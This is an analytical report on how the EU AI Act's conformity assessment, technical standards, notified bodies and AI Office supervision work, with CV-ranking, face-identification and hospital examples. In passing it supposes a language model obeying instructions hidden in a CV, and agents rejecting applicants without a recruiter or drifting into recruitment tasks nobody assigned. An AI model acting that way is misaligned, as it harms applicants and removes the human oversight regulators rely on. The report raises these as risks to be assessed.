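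The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, and testers can easily violate this assumption without noticing. Photographs of 250 people can be paired in 31,125 ways, but these pairs are not independent because each person appears in 249 of them. A single face that the system handles badly could cause many errors, and a sample of 250 people may not include such a face. To get 30,000 pairs with no one appearing twice, the tester would need 60,000 people. Consecutive frames from one video are not independent either, because they share the same lighting and camera.

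If developers adjust the system after each failure and retest it on the same photographs, it may eventually pass because they have fitted it to those photographs. Updating the system halfway through a test means the results come from two different systems.

Even a perfect test supports the claim only for the conditions and task tested. This service searches by comparing one face with everyone in a database. If the database holds 10,000 other people and each comparison independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, about 63% of searches will produce at least one false match. A buyer who thinks the claim describes searches may therefore be misled even if the claim is true.

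### Monitoring and incident reports

Testing before sale cannot cover everything that happens in use, so Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The original Act told the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The omnibus instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin.

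Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has at most 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

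The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among the draft's examples of possible incidents or malfunctions. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, mentions biometric identification that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. A person who is falsely matched once cannot tell that the error is part of such a pattern. The provider has to find the pattern in its monitoring data, so the quality of incident reports depends on the quality of the monitoring.

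Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities of an incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In practice, a firm that updates its software every week needs to keep old versions working, along with the data and settings they used.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reported that the Commission expected its final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, the reporting duty will have little practical effect before December 2027. Many large firms will then report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, for instance when an incident involves an assistant built on their own models. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority.

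### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Schnurr (2026) examines this definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe. The paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow reading. Schnurr traces the concept to older product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and the hazard has changed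 or the risk has increased. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

When a changed system needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide lets manufacturers keep tests and documents for aspects that the change does not affect. Those aspects are often easy to identify in a bridge or a lift, but much harder to identify in a neural network, because retraining to correct one kind of error can alter the system's behaviour elsewhere.

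The Act also leaves some doubt about how likely a change must be to affect compliance. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, while recital 128 uses the words "may affect". AESIA follows the recital and gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. The recital's reading is stricter because it would require a new assessment before anyone knows whether the change did any harm. Under the definition's reading, however, a provider often cannot tell whether a change affected compliance without repeating much of the assessment.

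The procedure determines who decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under Annex VI, the provider makes this decision itself. A vendor of CV-ranking software therefore judges its own updates, and has an obvious interest in finding that they are not substantial.

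Whether a change counts as a substantial modification can also determine when an older system loses its exemption from the high-risk rules, because recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

According to Schnurr, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also contains worked examples. Its test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The AI Office could use the same method, but it would need separate questions about bias and human oversight.

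### A ranking tool retrained every week

If the vendor retrains its CV-ranking software each week on the latest 12 months of applications, the purpose and kind of data stay the same, but the ranking may shift slightly between men and women or between age groups. Schnurr cites this kind of periodic retraining as a case close to routine maintenance, where the answer is uncertain.

Under Article 43(4), planned changes are not substantial modifications if the system continues to learn after sale and the provider set out the changes in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. A recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so this rule may not cover a team that retrains the software itself every Monday. The vendor can also argue from the general definition, which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system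 learns automatically.

The vendor should therefore be able to retrain every week without a new assessment if its plan sets real limits. A useful plan would state which data the vendor will use, which tests each version must pass, how much results may change for each group, and what happens if a version fails. A sentence such as "we will retrain the model regularly" should not be enough. Schnurr likewise argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

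The vendor should also compare every version with the one it originally assessed. Suppose the plan allows the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates to grow by 0.2 percentage points from one version to the next. After a year of weekly updates, the gap could have grown by more than 10 points without any update breaking the rule. The vendor should pool results over many weeks as well, because sampling error can hide small changes. If 20% of a fresh sample of 1,000 women are shortlisted, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a weekly test of that size would not reveal a shift of 0.2 points.

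Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Schnurr otherwise wants routine changes to remain outside the regime, so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems, and notes that reassessments would add to their burden. The added burden seems justified for systems under internal control, which have no expiring certificate or recurring outside audit.

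### A new underlying model

In another of Schnurr's cases, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model in its recruitment software with a newer version, which significantly changes the software's predictive accuracy. The interface and the intended purpose stay the same. Schnurr leaves the answer open because it depends on what the initial assessment anticipated.

The exception for continued learning fits this case poorly because the vendor replaced the model instead of letting it keep learning. The vendor could argue that it foresaw the replacement, but it could not have examined a model that did not yet exist to see whether it would treat foreign degrees differently or follow instructions hidden in a CV. A plan could at most specify tests that any replacement must pass. If those tests cover all the requirements that the model could affect, the vendor has a reasonable case that no new assessment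 is needed. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the new model needs one, even if it is more accurate on average.

The vendor may not know about the replacement if it uses the model through another company's servers. Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't specify how firms in the supply chain should tell one another about changes. The amended Article 25(4) helps somewhat by listing AI models among the supplies for which the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The vendor can use that agreement to demand notice of changes and continued access to the version it assessed.

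### New prompts, settings and tools

Providers can change a system's behaviour without retraining it. Schnurr lists revised system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), external tools, new data sources and altered safety filters among the changes that may affect risk. Adding an instruction to write dates in full is trivial, but adding one to mark down applicants for gaps in employment could disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Both edits take a minute, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether it is substantial.

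Changes to settings raise a similar problem. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the vendor's own interface to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor evidently foresaw that employers would use the interface, but it may not have assessed the consequences. A careful vendor would test the most extreme combinations of settings it allows, or restrict them.

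Giving an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out actions with limited supervision) a new tool can be a bigger change than giving it a new model. If a recruitment agent can now search the web, it may start to use information about applicants that the provider never examined for bias. If it gains access to email and can reject applicants without waiting for a recruiter, human oversight no longer works as assessed. Adding the email tool would very probably be a substantial change unless the provider had planned and assessed it from the start.

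A change of purpose can be a substantial modification even if the software stays the same. Schnurr describes a retailer that bought software to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeding it attendance data and performance reviews and adding an analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require it to carry out the new assessment. If the retailer only extended the original ranking to all its advertised jobs, the answer would be less clear, because the purpose would expand within a single listed use.

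General-purpose agents are harder still, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. An office agent might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, although no one decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr argues that Article 25, which makes a firm the provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, is not well suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's behaviour. Under the literal text, there is no new provider if nobody modified the purpose, so the applicants lose the protection they would have had if a dedicated recruitment tool had been used.

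### Connected systems and live experiments

A system can also become less safe without being changed itself. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores from a different distribution than the one their makers tested. The alarm system may miss a deteriorating patient, even though no one has made a substantial modification.

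Assessing each system separately cannot catch this. Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but each maker sees only part of the chain. The hospital sees all of it but may lack the data and expertise to test it.

Large online firms face another difficulty because they often test updates on live users. In an A/B test, the firm randomly sends some users to the new version and compares the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows providers to run such tests on high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr points out that an A/B test within an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The second view seems better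 for the CV-ranking software, since an applicant whom the experimental version rejects still loses the job opportunity.

### Trials of the procedure

In 2022, well before the AI Act became law, Luciano Floridi and colleagues published capAI, a procedure for assessing AI systems under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as a framework for organisational governance and for putting ethical requirements into practice. It guided a firm through an internal review of a system from design to retirement. The firm would also prepare a datasheet for the EU database and, if it wished, a scorecard for customers. Annex VI has no equivalent to the scorecard, and it lets the provider keep the whole assessment file private unless an authority asks for it. As Jacobs and colleagues note, capAI relied on an earlier draft of the Act, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

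Spain has tried the enacted procedure in a pilot regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI systems under the guidance of public authorities. Participants, technical advisers, prospective supervisory authorities and a group of experts helped develop the guide that AESIA issued in December 2025. Other guides in the set cover quality management, technical documentation, data and monitoring after sale. The guide's two main examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that records work attendance by biometric recognition. The guide is not binding, and its account of Article 43(3) predates the omnibus.

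The guide gives advice but no results, such as how long participants took, what they spent or which requirements they failed, so it is weak evidence of what they found hard. It does show that in December 2025 there were no harmonised standards or common specifications for the high-risk requirements, and no notified bodies under the AI Act. Companies could practise the internal check and prepare an application, but they could not complete the Annex VII procedure.

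The insulin pump's maker also has to fit the AI Act's requirements into the assessment under medical-device law, and AESIA notes that the Act does not expressly set out how. The agency's approach is to keep the structure of the medical procedure and add the AI checks to it. From this the maker knows where the checks belong, but not how accurate the pump's predictions must be or how many patients to test them on.

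Firms can still benefit from taking part in a sandbox, because notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take their sandbox reports into account, with the aim of speeding up the assessment. A published record of how participants tested their systems and which changes they treated as substantial would help the many providers outside the sandbox.

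## The technical standards that assessors measure against

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Auditors cannot check this requirement as written, because an audit compares evidence with criteria, and the article specifies no metric, test data or pass mark. The Act's rules on bias do not specify these either.

Suppose two assessors test the CV-ranking software on the same 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women. The software shortlists 200 men and 120 women. The first assessor compares the shortlisting rates, 20% and 12%, and reports a serious bias. The second considers only the applicants whom recruiters had judged qualified, 250 men and 150 women. The software shortlisted 80% of each group and nobody else, so the second assessor reports no bias. Both calculated correctly but measured different things. A third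 assessor might reject the second result, because the recruiters' judgements could themselves be biased.

A technical standard can specify which measure to use, which data to test on, how to run the test and what result is good enough to pass. If it specifies all four, competent assessors should reach the same verdict, but without a pass mark they can agree on the test result and still disagree about whether the software passes.

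### How a standard acquires legal effect

The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For high-risk AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The national bodies appoint experts, who draft the standards by consensus in working groups. CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to public comment through the national bodies, and their members normally hold a formal vote on the result.

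The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. Commission staff assess each finished standard against a checklist, which includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

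Because of the presumption of conformity, a provider that follows a cited standard does not have to prove that its method satisfies the Act. An authority that disagrees must find evidence. A provider may use its own method instead, but it must then justify that method. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

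### The missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August 2025, which the two bodies also missed.

In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

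Before knowing whether this would work, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the delay as one reason.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October.

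The last step, from vote to citation, took about four months. If CEN and CENELEC approved another standard at the end of December 2026 and the Commission again took four months, the citation would come around the end of April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have seven months to apply the standard, run the tests and complete their assessments. Large firms can start earlier by working from drafts, especially if their own staff sit on the committee, but they risk redoing the work when the text changes.

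As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It referred developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

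CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, but under the original Article 41, the Commission may act only if it also does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. That is hard to show while CEN and CENELEC keep promising delivery in the next few months.

Before it had cited EN 18286, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help providers choose methods but would not give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission would struggle to write detailed specifications quickly, since it relies on JTC 21 for much of the engineering expertise.

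### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

EN 18286 turns Article 17, on the quality management system, into procedures that an auditor can examine. The Commission had considered using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but found that its concept of risk and its overall aim were different.

The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated for comment in October 2025 defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, so software that satisfies its customers could still fail. A provider must first identify the rules that apply to it, decide which systems its quality management covers, and write a strategy for complying. Management must set a policy, assign responsibilities, and supply enough resources and competent staff. The published text may differ in detail.

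Further clauses require the provider to have procedures for each stage of a system's life. During development, these cover risks, design, data, testing and documentation. After release, they cover monitoring, suppliers, changes, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. The provider must also review whether the whole arrangement works. For instance, an auditor of the CV-ranking vendor could ask who decides what to do when the supplier of the underlying language model announces a new version, then check whether that person made the decision last time.

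The draft also has an annex on consulting people whom a system may affect. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a vendor could presumably conform without following its advice on consulting applicants.

One item on the Commission's checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this item badly, since its October 2025 draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The mismatch is understandable because Article 17 regulates the organisation, but it makes the standard very different from a conventional product specification.

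EN 18286 changes only one part of an assessor's job, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Articles 9 to 15, which cover the system itself. An assessor may find that the vendor has an excellent procedure for testing accuracy and still not know how accurate the software must be.

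### The standards still in draft

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, reports 35 JTC 21 projects under development in July 2026. These nine correspond most closely to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Draft | Subject | Related article |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
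| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 |

All nine standards were still in development in July, and European Parliament Research reported the same in October. The other standards depend most on the risk-management standard, because a provider needs to know which risks are serious before it can decide how much testing or oversight is enough. The risk-management standard was only a working draft in October 2025, when EN 18286 was already out for public comment.

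The draft standards cover accuracy only in part. prEN 18281 deals with computer vision, so it would help the maker of the face-identification service but not the vendor of the CV-ranking software. The vendor might use ISO/IEC 4213, an unfinished international standard on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems, but it would give no presumption of conformity unless the European standards organisations adopted it and the Commission cited it. An earlier edition of the Portail Qualité sheet listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness. In the July edition, that number refers to a draft on transparency, and no general draft on robustness is listed, though the sheet lists only about half of the 35 projects.

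JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, so following it will not give a presumption of conformity either.

### Bias: a limit or a procedure for choosing one

A provider worried about bias would use at least three of these drafts. One covers the quality of its data, and another covers how to measure and manage bias. The third, on risk management, determines what happens after the provider finds a bias, because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

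According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The provider must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", so it chooses the limit itself. This closely resembles ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, under which each manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable and must defend its decision.

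The CV-ranking vendor might allow a gap of at most three percentage points between the shortlisting rates of qualified men and qualified women. It would test the software, retrain it if the gap was larger, and keep measuring after release. A competitor might allow ten points and could follow the procedure just as faithfully.

The separate bias standard could still narrow this freedom. Its full title is weak evidence of its contents, but it includes "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias", which suggests agreed ways of measuring and responding to bias more than a maximum gap.

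JTC 21 has good reasons not to set a single numerical limit. The same standards must cover software that ranks job applicants, identifies faces and assesses benefit claims, and a gap that is tolerable in one use could be unlawful in another. Even within recruitment, the right measure depends on how reliable the data on applicants' qualifications are. Vendors might also stop improving their software once it met a fixed limit.

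A standard could require a particular measure, or set limits for particular uses, without imposing the same number on every provider. The European Commission's February 2025 review of all the drafts found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements. If the final texts remain general, each provider will decide what the law means by "appropriate" and record that decision in its own files.

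Even when the provider chose the limit, an assessor can usefully check that the provider set it before seeing the results, gave reasons for it, used a test large enough to detect a breach, and acted on any breach. A provider that raised its limit from three points to six after a bad result should find the change hard to justify.

A limit that was lax from the start is much harder for an assessor to reject. A notified body can find the remaining risk unacceptable under Article 9 even if the provider accepted it, but it would have to defend its own view of fairness against a provider that had followed the standard. Under internal control, the provider both chooses the limit and judges whether the system meets it.

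### The dispute over who writes the standards

Critics object that private committees are settling questions that belong to lawmakers and courts. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. For example, whether a difference between two groups of applicants amounts to unlawful discrimination is a legal and political question, even if engineers can agree on how to measure the difference.

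Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the body making these decisions (Euronews, 2025). Companies supplied 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Microsoft and IBM had four each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people.

In response, the European Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts conflict only slightly, since one puts business just above half and the other just below, and an independent consultant could be counted in either group. The combined figure also doesn't give civil society's share separately.

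Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. The Commission holds no official statistics, and CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The questionnaire's results are on the same platform, which requires a login. Headcounts are also a crude measure of influence, because a company that pays four engineers to attend every meeting and write text will probably have more influence than four volunteers who can only comment on it.

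Groups outside industry hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents ANEC's contribution to EN 18286 as a success for consumers. EU grants help pay for this work. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part.

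The Commission also argues that companies should take an active part in standard-setting because they know the technology and will have to apply the standards. This is a good reason to include them, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as fair, where their technical knowledge helps less and their interest is greatest.

Giving civil society more seats on the committee would only partly answer the criticism. If the final standards let providers set their own limits, the committee will have left each firm to decide how much bias is acceptable, and a better balanced committee might do the same.

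### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to widen participation, refers readers to their national standards bodies for details because ongoing projects are confidential.

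The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing them should be open too.

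The Commission's account of its role shifted during the dispute. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was "not responsible" for the content of standards or for how the organisations produced them. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it called that quotation incomplete and accepted a duty to monitor the work in detail and review the result. It still refused to release the drafts, arguing that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sells its standards. CEN-CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, and said these efforts went beyond its normal practice.

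The Commission argued that applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a fair reply to the demand to apply those rules in full, but not to the demand to publish who employs each expert, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's argument against publication was weak, since it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

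In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more.

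Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standard-setting more transparent, and made a series of suggestions (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The suggestions, announced on 27 November, are not binding. They also came late for the AI Act's first standards, since CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the overdue drafts within weeks.

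## Who may assess, and who oversees the largest firms' systems

Even if CEN and CENELEC finish the overdue standards, a provider that needs an outside assessment must still find a notified body. AESIA reported in December 2025 that there were none under the AI Act. A year later there were probably still none, partly because many member states had not appointed the authorities that designate them.

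### How a body becomes notified

A certifier or laboratory that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. The applicant describes the assessments and the types of AI system it wants to cover, and encloses an accreditation certificate if it has one. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a 2025 study of the national authorities, says that the notifying authority may entrust the checks to the national accreditation body.

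Under Article 31, the applicant must be independent of the provider it assesses, that provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. A company that advised the face-identification provider on its bias tests should therefore not assess the service afterwards.

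The applicant also needs permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It may subcontract some of the work if the provider agrees, but it must have enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. It must keep the provider's secrets and normally needs liability insurance. The requirements for independence and competence are hard to meet together, because many of the people who know how to find weaknesses in large AI models work for the companies that build them.

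If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it proved its competence in another way. The body can then start work. The Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page.

A designation covers only certain kinds of system. The omnibus added a list of codes for these, some for the product or biometric use and others for the technology. An applicant might seek designation under the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. Systems based on general-purpose models have their own technology code, and agents fall under "emerging" technologies. A body with expertise in conventional face recognition may therefore lack the designation for a service built on a general-purpose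 model.

The Act doesn't specify which standard an accredited applicant must meet. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) chose one preferred standard for each procedure because accreditations based on different standards would be hard to compare. For Annex VII, the preferred standard is EN ISO/IEC 17065. Since April 2023, accreditation bodies have had to use the preferred standards unless a country's notifying authorities publish a different choice.

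During the project, some commenters objected that ISO/IEC 17065 does not cover the professional judgement that assessors often need. The project team replied that the standard's general competence requirement covers it. This reply is unconvincing for AI while most of the technical standards are unfinished.

### Shortcuts for existing notified bodies

Hundreds of companies already assess lifts, toys, medical devices and other products under EU law. The omnibus gives them two ways to start assessing AI systems sooner.

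The first is a single application, which lets a body apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law together and undergo one assessment for both. Existing notified bodies can also use this procedure, and can reuse documents from their earlier designations. A body that works under several product laws needs to apply under the AI Act only once. However, the procedure is available only where the product law provides for it, so lawmakers may have to amend some product laws before bodies can use it.

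The second is a temporary power that lets bodies notified under a product law assess AI in products without being designated under the AI Act. A body can use it only if an authority has already checked, as part of that notification, that the body meets Article 31's main tests of independence and competence, which include knowledge of AI. An authority that approved a lift assessor in 2016 is unlikely to have checked for knowledge of AI, so many bodies may need a new review before they can use the power.

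Bodies that use this power must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether the power ends then. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), it lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which is until about the application deadline. The article itself sets that deadline but does not say that the power ends. The AI rules for products start to apply on 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, a body still waiting for designation at that point could not assess AI products just when manufacturers began to need it.

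Neither shortcut helps providers of biometric systems much. The temporary power covers only AI in products, and the rules for biometric systems start eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027. A face-identification provider that cannot use internal control will need a newly designated body by then or have to delay its launch.

### Where an assessor can apply

Member states had to appoint a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute surveyed their progress on 17 June 2026.

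| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One designated, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

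A designated authority may not be ready to process applications. Finland has four notifying authorities and Slovenia has five, so an applicant in either country must first find the right one. Spain had a supervisory agency, a pilot sandbox and a detailed guide to conformity assessment, but its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

Germany matters more than most because the TÜV companies, among Europe's best-known certifiers, are based there. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) said on its *Notification* page that authorities that already approve assessors under product laws would also do so for AI, unless lawmakers decided otherwise. The agency itself approves assessors for radio equipment. After the June survey, the upper house of parliament cleared the national law implementing the AI Act. The certifiers' association, TÜV-Verband, welcomed this in its *KI-MIG* statement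 and called for market surveillance to be built up quickly.

A certificate from a notified body is valid throughout the EU, so a few working authorities could in principle approve enough certifiers for the whole market. But a certifier has to apply to the authority in the country where it is established. A company based in Vienna cannot apply in Copenhagen, though it could set up a subsidiary there to do so.

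### What the notified bodies expect

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the system to fail for those devices unless policies change. After the political agreement on the omnibus, it said that designation procedures could begin only once the EU and member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. The law has allowed bodies to apply since August 2025, but an application is of little use without an authority and a procedure to handle it.

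If an authority opens its procedure on 1 February 2027 and takes a year to designate a body, that body will have six months to assess its clients' devices before the rules apply. Medical-device assessments in Spain take 6 to 12 months on average, so a manufacturer that applied on the first day might only just finish in time. Later applicants would have to wait for staff to become free. Team-NB also expects the late standards to make each assessment more complex, because assessors can't rely on a presumption of conformity.

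Team-NB's forecast warrants some caution because its members would benefit from an easier route to designation, but its account of the delay is credible. The omnibus cites member states' delay in setting up conformity assessment frameworks as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

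### The AI Office's exclusive competence

In two situations, amended Article 75 makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of the provider, rather than a national authority. These situations cover many of the systems that large technology firms sell.

The first is when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The AI Office would supervise a CV-ranking tool that Google built on its Gemini model, but a national authority would normally supervise the same tool if an independent vendor built it. If that vendor replaced Gemini with its own model, supervision would move to the AI Office. Because the rule covers whole groups, a firm cannot avoid the AI Office's supervision by placing its model and its product in different subsidiaries.

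This first rule has four exceptions, which leave the system with national authorities:

- AI systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as diagnostic software
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, within limits set by Article 74(6)
- systems for the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges research the law

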